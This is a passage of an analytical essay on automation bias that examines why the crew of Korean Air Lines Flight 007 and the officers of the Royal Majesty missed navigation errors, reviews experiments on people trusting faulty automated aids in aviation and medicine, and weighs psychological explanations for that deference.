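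Forgetting to select INS would take only one slip, and the circumstances made it easier. Crews leaving Anchorage normally used the beacon there to find their route before selecting INS, but the beacon was out of service. Korean Air's procedures did not clearly explain what to do instead, according to Admiral Cloudberg. Other crews generally watched their distance from the route on the INS and chose a heading that reduced it. This crew evidently did not, and after they dialled in a heading towards Bethel, no obvious event prompted them to select INS. Degani's argument from standard procedure is weaker here because the beacon outage had disrupted the usual sequence.

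Other crews made both mistakes. Degani mentions more than a dozen incidents in which crews selected INS mode but did not notice that the INS was not steering the plane, and others in which crews used heading mode to avoid thunderstorms and then failed to return to INS. ICAO found in its review that the second mistake was not uncommon after detours for weather or rerouting by controllers. In 1985 a Japan Airlines 747 in heading mode strayed 60 miles into the same Soviet airspace, and the Soviets escorted it out.

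In *case study korean air lines 007*, Albright (2013), a pilot with many hours on this model of 747 and the same INS, finds it plausible that the crew failed to switch out of heading mode. His experience gives his view some weight, but he also cites the airline's other accidents, which are little evidence of which mistake this crew made. He mentions another theory, in which the crew skipped some waypoints because the INS could hold only nine, and the aircraft turned directly towards Seoul after the eighth. That theory requires the INS to have been steering, which the recorded heading rules out.

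The crew seem at least as likely to have forgotten to select INS as to have selected it too late, although most detailed accounts favour late selection. If they selected it too late, the amber light was on for nearly five hours. If they forgot, the INS light was off for the whole flight, and the selector still pointed to heading.

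## Why did the crew not notice for five hours?

The pilots of Flight 007 were experienced. Admiral Cloudberg reports that the captain, Chun Byung-in, had over 10,600 flying hours, more than half of them on the Boeing 747, and had flown between Seoul and Anchorage more than 80 times. According to ICAO, Korean Air Lines taught its crews to use the INS in a six-hour ground course, followed by two long training flights. The ground course included practice on a mock-up of the control panel. On this flight the captain flew the aircraft and the co-pilot handled the radio.

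The aircraft had arrived in Anchorage with a fault in one of its two compass systems, and the airline put off the repair until it reached Seoul. The other system could supply both pilots' instruments, so the aircraft was fit to fly, but ICAO's investigators thought the fault should have made the crew more watchful than usual.

### What the crew could have seen

The table lists the main signs that something was wrong, in the order in which they became available.

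| Time (UTC) | Cue | Automated? | How visible | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 13:10 | Cross-track error on the INS displays | Yes | Only if a pilot selected it | 6 NM at Cairn Mountain, rising to 160 NM at NEEVA |
| From about 13:33 | Bethel radio beacon | Partly, since a pilot had to tune it | On the instrument panel | The beacon passing 12 NM to the left |
| From 13:49 | Course-deviation bar | Yes | In front of the pilots | The bar at the end of its scale |
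| From 13:49 | Position on the INS displays | Yes | Only if a pilot selected it and compared it with the flight plan | Coordinates too far north at every waypoint |
| 14:32 | Lost radio contact near NABIE | No | Impossible to miss | An aircraft out of range, or a bad radio |
| 15:58 | Late arrival at NEEVA | Partly, since the crew had to compare the times | In the crew's own reports | A slower flight than planned |
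| From about 16:00 | Weather radar, set to map the ground | Partly, since a pilot had to choose this setting | On the radar screen | Islands and coasts in the wrong places |
| 18:05 | Winds that differed from those of KE 015 | Partly, since the crews had to compare them | The crew of KE 015 raised it | Two aircraft in different air |

The crew's best chance to notice the error came at Bethel. The INS normally drifted by less than 2 NM per hour, so after 49 minutes an aircraft it was steering should have passed almost directly over the beacon. At 31,000 feet, the distance reading would then have fallen to about 5 NM, which is the aircraft's height. Flight 007 passed 12 NM to the north, so its reading cannot have fallen below about 13 NM, and the needle pointing to the beacon would have swung slowly to the left. The course-deviation bar, which shows a pilot which side of the route he is on,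 would have moved as far as it could go. The bar could be set to the INS or to radio beacons, and either setting would have revealed the error.

The beacon may also help explain how the error began. ICAO gives its range to the east as about 135 NM, less than the 175 NM that other accounts imply. With the shorter range, the crew could first have received the beacon at about 13:33, roughly when the aircraft crossed the 7.5 NM limit for engaging INS mode. If they waited for the beacon before selecting INS, they could have been just too late. The shorter range therefore makes late selection somewhat more likely.

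After Bethel the error grew quickly. ICAO put the aircraft 60 NM off its route at NABIE. Some accounts give about 100 miles, which may be the figure for the next waypoint, NUKKS. Even at 60 NM, the latitude on the INS display would have been nearly a degree too far north, and at NEEVA more than two degrees.

The other cues were more ambiguous. When the crew reached NABIE, the Anchorage controller tried to call them through a relay station on St Paul Island and heard only unintelligible signals. KE 015, supposedly on the same route a few minutes behind, got through and passed on the crew's report. This difference in reception might have made the crew wonder where they were. But one of their radios had been noisy on the flight from New York, and the flight recorder shows that they were using that radio until 14:35. Ground staff in Anchorage had tested it and found nothing wrong, but a faulty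 radio was still an easy explanation.

On the planned route, the aircraft should also have been within range of two navigation beacons, one on St Paul Island when it reached NABIE and one at Shemya, in the Aleutian Islands, when it reached NEEVA. It was probably too far north to receive either. The crew never reported a problem with the beacons, so they either did not try to use them or did not think the failure worth mentioning.

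The late arrival at NEEVA was a poor clue that the aircraft was off course. The crew first expected to pass it at 15:49, changed this to 15:53, and reported passing it at 15:58. Between NABIE and NEEVA, which are about 600 NM apart, the aircraft moved another 100 NM away from its route, but this lengthened its path by only about 8 NM, or little more than a minute of flying. Headwinds probably caused most of the delay, since the crew reported a 55-knot wind from the west at NEEVA.

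The weather radar would have been much more informative. It had a range of 200 NM and could map coastlines. Korean Air Lines crews commonly used it for this, although the airline did not require it. The Commander Islands and the Kamchatka Peninsula, which should have stayed to the right of the aircraft, were ahead of it or beneath it. ICAO concluded that either the radar was not working properly or the crew did not use it to map the ground. ICAO found no sign of a fault, so the crew probably didn't use it this way. There was thick cloud over southern Kamchatka, and in bad weather crews preferred to use the radar to look for storms.

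At 18:05 the crew of KE 015 asked why they had a tailwind while Flight 007 did not. Their wind was 35 knots from the north-east, almost directly behind them. Flight 007 reported 15 knots from the south-west, nearly straight ahead, a difference of almost 50 knots along the direction of flight. Yet both crews believed they were on the same route, four minutes and 2,000 feet apart. After a pause, someone on Flight 007 replied, "maybe it can be so," which ICAO took as a sign that the crew were less aware of their situation than they should have been. The question was the only time other people pointed out something puzzling to the crew, and it came about twenty minutes before the attack.

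### Why the waypoint alert was misleading

An alert light on the INS control panel seemed to confirm that all was well. It came on shortly before the aircraft was due at each waypoint, and the system then moved on to the next leg of the route, even though the aircraft was far from the waypoint.

The crew did not notice that they were off course because the INS registered a waypoint as passed even when the aircraft was far to one side of it. The aircraft only had to cross an imaginary line running through the waypoint at right angles to the route.

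The INS also calculated the time to the next waypoint from the aircraft's progress along the planned route, so the time ran down to zero as the aircraft drew level with the waypoint, just as it would have on the correct route. The crew could give the controllers sensible estimates and then see the alert come on at about the expected moment. Neither the estimate nor the alert reflected how far the aircraft was to one side of the route, but the crew may have taken the match between them as confirmation that they were on course.

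The distance to the waypoint did reflect the aircraft's deviation from its route. The INS measured that distance from the aircraft's real position, so it could never fall below the cross-track error. When the aircraft drew level with NABIE, the remaining time was close to zero, but the remaining distance was still about 60 NM. Both numbers appeared on the same display setting, so a pilot who read one could also see the other.

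The mismatch was much harder to see just after a waypoint. If an aircraft is a distance *x* to the side of its route at the start of a leg of length *L*, the straight-line distance to the next waypoint is √(*L*² + *x*²). On a 300 NM leg, being 50 NM to the side adds only 4 NM to the displayed distance, and being 100 NM to the side adds 16 NM. Whenever a crew reported passing one reporting point, they had to give an estimate for the next. If they mainly consulted the display then, they read it when they were least likely to notice the mismatch.

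### Skipped checks and fatigue

Following the procedures in the airline's manuals would have exposed the error. The crew should have flown carefully over Bethel, the last beacon before the ocean, compared the INS with it and checked their track on the way out. At each ocean waypoint, when the alert light came on, they should have compared the position on each INS unit with their clearance. They should then have watched for the turn onto the next leg, checked the next waypoint's coordinates against the flight plan and plotted their position on a chart.

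ICAO inferred from the aircraft's track that the crew did not carry out these procedures properly, since no record exists of what they checked. The crew may have skipped the checks or done them too superficially to notice what the displays showed. If they had plotted their true position at NABIE and NEEVA, they would almost certainly have realized that they were off the route.

Tiredness may have been one reason. The crew had left Seoul on 27 August and spent 22 hours in Anchorage, then 31 hours in New York, where the local time was 13 hours behind Korea. They then flew back to Anchorage through Toronto and had just under 12 hours of rest. The flight to Seoul left at 4 a.m. in Anchorage, which was 10 p.m. in Korea, and the missile struck at 3:26 a.m. Korean time. They were therefore working during part of the night whether their bodies were on Anchorage or Korean time.

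Each crew member had rested longer than the airline's minimum, and the captain had flown 80 hours in the previous month, against a limit of 90. ICAO found the crew physically fit but said that repeated time zone changes and heavy flying schedules could have caused fatigue and made them less interested in the progress of the flight. On the voice recording, the co-pilot seems to find the flight tedious, and according to Admiral Cloudberg, the crew discussed whether senior pilots could avoid this tiring route.

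### Other crews who did not notice

In most of the heading-mode incidents that ICAO reviewed, the aircraft strayed less than 60 NM. But in May 1983, three months before the loss of Flight 007, an aircraft in heading mode went 250 NM off its route, further than Flight 007 was at NEEVA. Its crew passed two waypoints without noticing. Drawing on their experience of the flight, they suggested that complacency, boredom and fatigue on all-night flights over water had probably contributed, though researchers dispute how much "complacency" explains.

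In the September 1983 incident that a flight engineer caught after about two hours, all the aircraft's navigation equipment was working. The pilots had not looked at the mode indicators after the captain changed heading, and the crew had used no other navigation aid to track the flight's progress. Later information suggested that long night flights over the ocean make even well-disciplined crews much less alert. In some of the other cases, investigators believed that the autopilot had disengaged without the crew noticing.

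These incidents make the behaviour of Flight 007's crew easier to understand, since other trained crews missed the same kind of error for hours. But they do not show how common such mistakes were. Crews who noticed the wrong mode after a minute would have had little reason to report it, so nobody knows how many caught the mistake early.

### Was it automation bias?

ICAO described something close to automation bias, though it didn't use the term. It suggested that on a long flight over water, with only small turns to make, the crew might have been content to accept the waypoint signal without doing the normal checks. On this account, they relied on an automated cue instead of finding out where they were. This fits the crew's reports of passing Bethel, NABIE, NEEVA and NIPPI. Each time, they took an alert that meant "level with the waypoint" as proof that they were over it.

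The conditions that Jovchevski and colleagues set for automation bias also seem to hold. Evidence against the crew's belief was easily available, the manuals gave them a reason to check it, and they had time to do so once the aircraft was cruising on autopilot. If they never looked, this would be the weak form of the bias, as with the driver who does not see the no-entry sign.

One objection to calling this automation bias is that the INS was calculating the aircraft's position correctly, and its displays contradicted the crew's belief that they were on course from the first hour. In Skitka's experiments, the automated aid could be wrong, and participants should have checked it against separate gauges. On Flight 007, the automated system was itself the best check, so the crew could have avoided disaster by using it more.

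This objection shows that the crew were right to trust the accuracy of the INS. Admiral Cloudberg cites expert testimony to the US Congress that the largest INS error recorded on the North Pacific routes was 17 NM. The crew's mistake was to assume that the INS was also steering the aircraft. This can still count as automation bias, because a person can use one output of a system as a replacement for consulting another. The crew seem to have relied on the alert and the time, which were easy to read and apparently reassuring, instead of checking the cross-track error and the coordinates, which took a little more effort.

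Another objection is that no automated advice was wrong. This rules out a commission error, since the heading of 245° did not come from the INS. An omission error is possible but not clear, because the INS had measured the deviation and could display it, and only failed to warn the crew. It would be an omission error if the crew took the lack of a warning as evidence that they were on course. But a crew who forgot to look would have left the same track on the radar.

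The most serious difficulty is the lack of evidence from the cockpit. The voice recording that ICAO analysed covers only about the last tenth of the flight, so nobody knows what the crew looked at when they passed Bethel or how they explained what they saw. One of them may have seen the deviation bar at the end of its scale and decided that it was on the wrong setting, which would be a different mistake from never looking at it.

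Degani describes the failure as a mode error, in which the crew acted as if the autopilot were in INS mode when it was holding a heading. This description needs less evidence and is probably the safest, because it is true whether they forgot to select INS or selected it too late. However, it does not explain why the crew still held this false belief after four reporting points.

Fatigue could explain why the crew did not notice, since tired people check less. But the crew kept giving position reports, calculating estimates, passing on winds and asking to climb. The tasks they seem to have neglected mattered only if the navigation had gone wrong. We would expect this pattern from a crew who thought the INS was keeping them on route, but also from a tired crew who did only what controllers would notice if they left it out. The similar incidents don't show which explanation is right, because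 the best-described ones also happened at night, to crews who had an INS on board. A rested crew making the same mistake in the middle of the day would be better evidence for automation bias.

ICAO formally described the failure as a lack of "situational awareness and flight deck co-ordination". Coordination is relevant because any of the three people in the cockpit could have noticed the error, as the flight engineer did in the September incident. But ICAO's description does not explain why none of them did, and it is compatible with both fatigue and automation bias. The most reasonable conclusion is that the crew made a mode error, and that weak automation bias, probably together with fatigue, kept them from discovering it. The mode error is well supported, while the rest is a plausible interpretation of what the crew failed to do.

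### The Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a clearer example because the ship's automated system gave the wrong position and its officers received evidence from outside that system. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the following night. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totalled about $7 million.

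Soon after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating its position from speed and direction (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The autopilot followed these estimates, which didn't account for the wind and current slowly pushing the ship west, until the ship ran aground. A warning light on the receiver flashed throughout, but according to Marine Link, the receiver was in the chart room, which people seldom visited at sea.

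As a safeguard, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now also using dead reckoning, so the two agreed. The captain visited the bridge several times and checked the chart and a map on the radar screen, but the officers had plotted the chart positions from the GPS, and the map relied on it too.

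The ship also had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which the officers treated as a backup. The chief officer told the NTSB that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already around 14 miles off its route by 17:00, and a working Loran-C receiver should have shown a much larger difference.

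At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a target on the radar and took it to be the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It appeared when and where the GPS position led him to expect the buoy. The glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but when the captain asked whether he had seen the buoy, he said the ship had passed it. The ship was so far west that the target must have been something else.

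At about 20:30, under the next officer of the watch, a lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them, and nobody told the captain. The ship ran aground just before 22:30.

The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* fitted an ambiguous radar target to the position he already believed. His successor heard lookouts report lights that should have made him check that position, but he carried on. His behavior is closer to the strong form of automation bias, although nobody can be sure that he understood what the lights meant. Flight 007's crew had no lookouts, and nothing outside the aircraft contradicted them as directly. To find their error, the ship's officers had to doubt their automated position, whereas Flight 007's crew only had to read theirs.

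The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, faults in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that this stresses automation at the expense of basic seamanship. For example, nobody had reset the depth alarm from 0 to 3 metres after leaving Bermuda, and at 3 metres it would have sounded as the ship crossed earlier shoals. The objection is fair about the alarm, since the officers could have forgotten to set it whether or not they trusted the GPS. It is weaker about the buoy and the lights because, although checking them was also basic seamanship, the GPS gave the officers reason to think they already knew where they were.

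## Do people miss more with an automated aid than without one?

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* might have ignored the lights even without GPS, and the crew of Flight 007 might have strayed with only a compass and a chart. The accidents cannot show whether automation made the difference, because no second crew faced the same conditions without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in a laboratory in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). The fullest account is in Skitka's NASA report.

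### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a computer, about 67 minutes in all. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, with different buttons for red and blue waypoints. The third task was to watch a set of gauges. If one gauge went into the red, they had to press its button, and if the gauges went into the red together, they had to press a reset button. They had ten seconds to respond before the gauges returned to normal.

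Half of the students had an automated aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not announce six, and for another six it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but told them the gauges and the map were always right. The other half did the same tasks with no aid.

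| Events | Aided students (average) | Unaided students (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 correct (94%) | 71.85 correct (82%) |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 followed (65%) | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the difference. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the aided students followed 65% of them. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six, and only one student followed none.

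The 3% figure makes the unaided students look better than they were. On the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even of the wrong button. On ordinary events only the correct press counted, which is probably why the unaided students got 18% of those wrong. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

Overall, the aided students did better. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events on which the aid failed. Skitka and her co-authors wrote in the abstract of their 1999 article that the unaided students "out-performed" the others, but that is true only of those 12 events. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The advantage disappears if a mistake on one of the 12 events does nearly twice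 as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one.

The students also did little better than the aid would have done alone. Someone who did exactly what it recommended, and nothing else, would have scored 88. The students scored 88.67, even though they also had perfectly accurate gauges. They caught some of the aid's failures but lost almost as much through mistakes on events it had announced correctly.

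The students did not overrate the aid, either. In a questionnaire afterwards, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right; the true figure for both was 94%. This counts against the simplest explanation of overreliance, that people think the machine is better than it is. Anyone who believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong should have checked the gauge, which was always right, every time. However, the students gave these estimates after seeing the aid fail, and may have thought more highly of it at the start.

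Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (the correlation was −0.44). Skitka's commentary reverses this finding because it treats an estimate of how often the aid failed as a measure of how reliable people thought it was. The correlation doesn't show whether doubt led some students to check the gauges, because those who checked for other reasons would also have discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

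The students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, and found the work just as hard. This suggests that they did not miss events on the gauges because they were concentrating on the joystick.

The same kinds of error recurred in a second experiment, in which Skitka gave the aid to all 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. The students missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. Because no group worked without the aid, the experiment could not measure how much the aid contributed to these errors.

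### When a machine's reliability stays the same

Six years earlier, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how well people supervise an automated monitoring system. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

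For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. Since the routine was constantly poor for some of them, its quality cannot fully explain the difference. People seem to have checked more when the routine's performance kept changing.

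Parasuraman and his colleagues also had people monitor the system with no other task. These people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the monitoring itself was not too hard, and the lapses came when people also had to handle the joystick and the fuel. Skitka's students also had a joystick to attend to, which may be one reason they neglected the gauges.

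This finding fits Flight 007 rather badly. The crew had few competing tasks over the ocean, so this experiment suggests they should have monitored the navigation well. But the participants watched a screen for only half an hour, which gave them little time to become bored, and they were not necessarily tired. The experiment doesn't show how well people monitor when they have almost nothing to do for five hours at night.

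In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), a review of later research, Lyell and Coiera found that people showed automation bias even when they had only one task. This typically happened when they had to diagnose a problem rather than monitor for one, and when the aid's answer was complicated to check.

### Professional pilots

Students in psychology experiments have little to lose by missing a gauge, and they have had only a few minutes' training. Pilots have years of practice at comparing instruments, so they may not make the same mistakes.

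Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of modern aircraft, with computer displays in place of most dials, in simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. The pilots made errors, but those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation made fewer.

The best-known result concerns a false fire warning. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them recognise an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a fire warning that none of those indicators confirmed. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not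 enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

By the standard that the pilots endorsed in their own answers, they had shut down an engine on too little evidence. This counts against defending the shutdown as sensible caution, although a burning engine is much more dangerous than a stopped one. Pilots in a simulator also expect emergencies and know that nobody will die if they overreact, but their answers count against that defence too.

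Some of them may not have realised that. Mosier and her colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but which had never appeared. A pilot who had seen only the message could sincerely report having seen other signs of fire.

These false memories make it harder to tell weak automation bias from strong, because pilots may give the same account afterwards in either case. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* could also have made his doubtful report of comparing GPS with Loran-C in good faith, remembering the result he expected.

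The false fire warning does not show what pilots would have done without automation. Aviation Today cites an experiment by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Aviation Today presents the shutdowns as errors, but does not describe the emergency or say how many crews took part. The difference is large and in the same direction as the students' results, though one would want both details before relying on it.

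### Comparisons in medicine

In medicine, researchers can compare commission errors with and without an aid, as Skitka could not, because a doctor without an aid can still make the same wrong decision as one misled by it.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. They pooled four studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so if doctors make the wrong decision in 20 cases out of 100 on their own, the estimate implies about 25 with a misleading aid. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, the review also reported that clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

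Four studies are a weak basis for a general figure. Lyell and Coiera found that researchers reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few had tested whether it differed significantly from behavior in a control condition.

A later experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, did have a control condition. They had 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree each prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Every patient's list of medicines contained one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the prescribing software warned about the dangerous medicine. For another three, the control condition, it did no checking. For the other three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the experimenters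 told them always to check the warnings against it.

| Error | No checking by the software | Correct warnings | Faulty warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students therefore made both kinds of error more often with faulty software than with none. Some of the 64% may reflect caution, because an unsure student may think it safer to leave a medicine out, but checking the drug reference would have resolved the doubt.

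The effect on missed problems looks much smaller here than in the flight experiment. Medical students missed about 1.6 times as many dangerous medicines with faulty software as without it, whereas Skitka's aided students missed almost 14 times as many events as the unaided ones. Most of this contrast comes from how hard the tasks were. A gauge in the red is easy to see, so the unaided flyers missed almost nothing, while the medical students missed half of the dangerous medicines on their own. The increases are much closer in percentage points, at 29 for the medicines and 38 for the flight events. This is also a reason for caution about Goddard's 26%, since a relative increase depends heavily on how often people make mistakes without help.

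An aid can also help more when the task is difficult. The students made 320 prescribing errors of all kinds without the software's checks, 132 with correct warnings and 597 with faulty ones. If they had behaved the same way however often the software failed, it would have reduced the total as long as it failed for fewer than about 40% of patients. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although some are worse than others.

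The experimenters expected interruptions and longer lists of medicines to make the bias worse, but neither made a significant difference. This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and his colleagues' finding that competing tasks matter. An interruption that ends before the student returns to the prescription may distract less than a joystick that needs constant attention.

Recent experiments mostly find that wrong AI advice makes people less accurate, though the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people with a biased AI aid misclassified an average of 2.2 of ten critical tissue samples, compared with 0.7 for people without it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading X-rays by about 5 percentage points, while correct feedback raised it by 13.

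In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This is within Goddard's range and far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. But the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the experts. Another difference is that the experts had made their own estimate before they saw the AI's.

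### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Skitka's aid failed about once every five and a half minutes. A navigation system may work for years without a serious fault, so its users have far less reason to be suspicious. They probably check less than the students did, in which case the experiments understate how often real operators miss a failure. But the unaided students had something to respond to about every forty seconds. Someone who watches a gauge without an aid for hours before it moves will surely miss more than 3% of events. Both groups are likely to do worse when failures are rare, and these results don't show whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

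A more serious objection is that the stakes in many experiments were low. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used people recruited online, who earned more by working fast and had no stake in the decisions. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. The survey suggests that much of the apparent bias may come from participants who had no incentive to check.

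Other evidence suggests that expertise helps. In some of the medical studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 4%. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

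But expertise does not remove the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found both complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had also trained for the task they were doing.

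It seems safe to conclude that an imperfect aid can make people, including professionals, miss things they would otherwise have noticed. The experiments give no single figure for how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Applying Skitka's 41% to airline crews would mean assuming that all of these stay the same.

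Flight 007 also differs from the experiments in how long people had to notice the error. Skitka's students had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red, and some who missed it might have looked a minute later. The crew had more than five hours, during which the error kept growing. To find out whether automation makes people overlook something for that long, researchers would have to compare crews with and without automation on whole night flights.

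## Why do people defer to the machine?

Comparing people with and without an aid can show that the aid makes them miss things, but not why. Psychologists have offered five main explanations: people let their attention drift to other work, use the aid's answer as a mental shortcut, believe the machine is more capable than they are, feel it shares their responsibility, or avoid the effort of checking. Several of these could be true of the same person, but they are worth separating. A brighter warning light might recapture a pilot's attention, but it would not help a pilot who sees the contrary evidence and still believes the computer is right.

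### Attention and uneventful use

If the problem is attention, people should miss more of the machine's errors when they have other tasks to do and monitor it well when they don't. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found this pattern in their flight simulation. Other results fit less well. Interruptions made no significant difference to the medical students whom Lyell and colleagues tested, and the students who had an automated aid in Skitka's study do not seem to have neglected the gauges to focus on the joystick.

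In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey present a model of both complacency and automation bias that centres on attention. A pilot who flies the same ocean route every week, for example, starts with some readiness to leave the navigation to the machine, which they call his complacency potential. It depends partly on his attitude to technology and partly on the system, including how reliable and consistent it is and how much it does by itself.

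Whether this readiness leads him to monitor less depends on the situation, such as how many other tasks he has and how tired he is. If it does, he pays less attention to the instruments that would let him work out the aircraft's position himself, perhaps by looking at them less often or without taking in what they show. His knowledge of the situation becomes patchy, but this does no harm while the system is right. If the system then misses a problem, he is likely to make an omission error, and if it gives a wrong instruction, a commission error.

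The model also includes feedback. The system works on almost every flight, so a pilot who monitors it less sees no bad result and becomes readier to leave it alone next time. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people who repeatedly get away with a careless habit stop thinking of it as careless. A failure has the opposite effect, but only if the pilot notices it. If he has stopped comparing instruments, he will miss a small error and remember the flight as another success.

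*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct performance did. But an ocean crew may never experience a failure. The captain of Flight 007 knew the route well, and if the model is right, each uneventful crossing would have made checking seem less necessary. Skitka's experiment could hardly capture this effect, because her aid failed every few minutes. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) came closer by letting people use a system that worked repeatedly and then studying its first failure.

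The model has so many inputs that it is hard to see what result would refute it. It is supported if extra work makes people miss more, but it could also explain the opposite result by the person's attitude or the system's reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves offer it as a framework for further research.

Competing tasks are also a poor explanation for lapses in a quiet cockpit. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls. On their theory, a crew with almost nothing to do would have less attention available when something went wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's single-task group performed well, which fits the theory only if the shrinkage takes longer than a laboratory session.

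### Shortcuts, authority and shared responsibility

The original definition of automation bias contains an explanation, since it describes the aid's output as a heuristic, or mental shortcut. If people use the aid this way, they are likely to accept its answer even when they know the aid can be wrong and can easily check the evidence. The students in Skitka's experiment often did so, although they could have caught the errors by glancing at a gauge.

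However, few people follow an aid blindly. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes an experiment with an aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed it 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it recommended the worse manoeuvre, so they evidently sometimes looked beyond its answer. An earlier experiment in the paper found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

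Another possibility is that people see the machine as an authority. If so, they should rely on it more when they rate it more highly, and side with it over equally good sources. Skitka's questionnaire provides some support for this. Students who thought that the aid helped them respond more accurately made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6). But all 40 students with the aid correctly recalled that the gauges were always accurate, and only three said that the aid was. Students who followed the aid against a gauge are therefore very unlikely to have done so because they thought it was the better source.

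The idea of shared responsibility comes from research on groups. People often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If people treat a machine as a partner, social loafing should make them less watchful when they feel that the machine is also monitoring.

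Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations similar to those for accuracy. However, agreeing with that statement is close to admitting to leaving the gauges to the aid, so it may describe the behaviour without explaining it. A better test is to make some people feel more responsible and see whether they check more.

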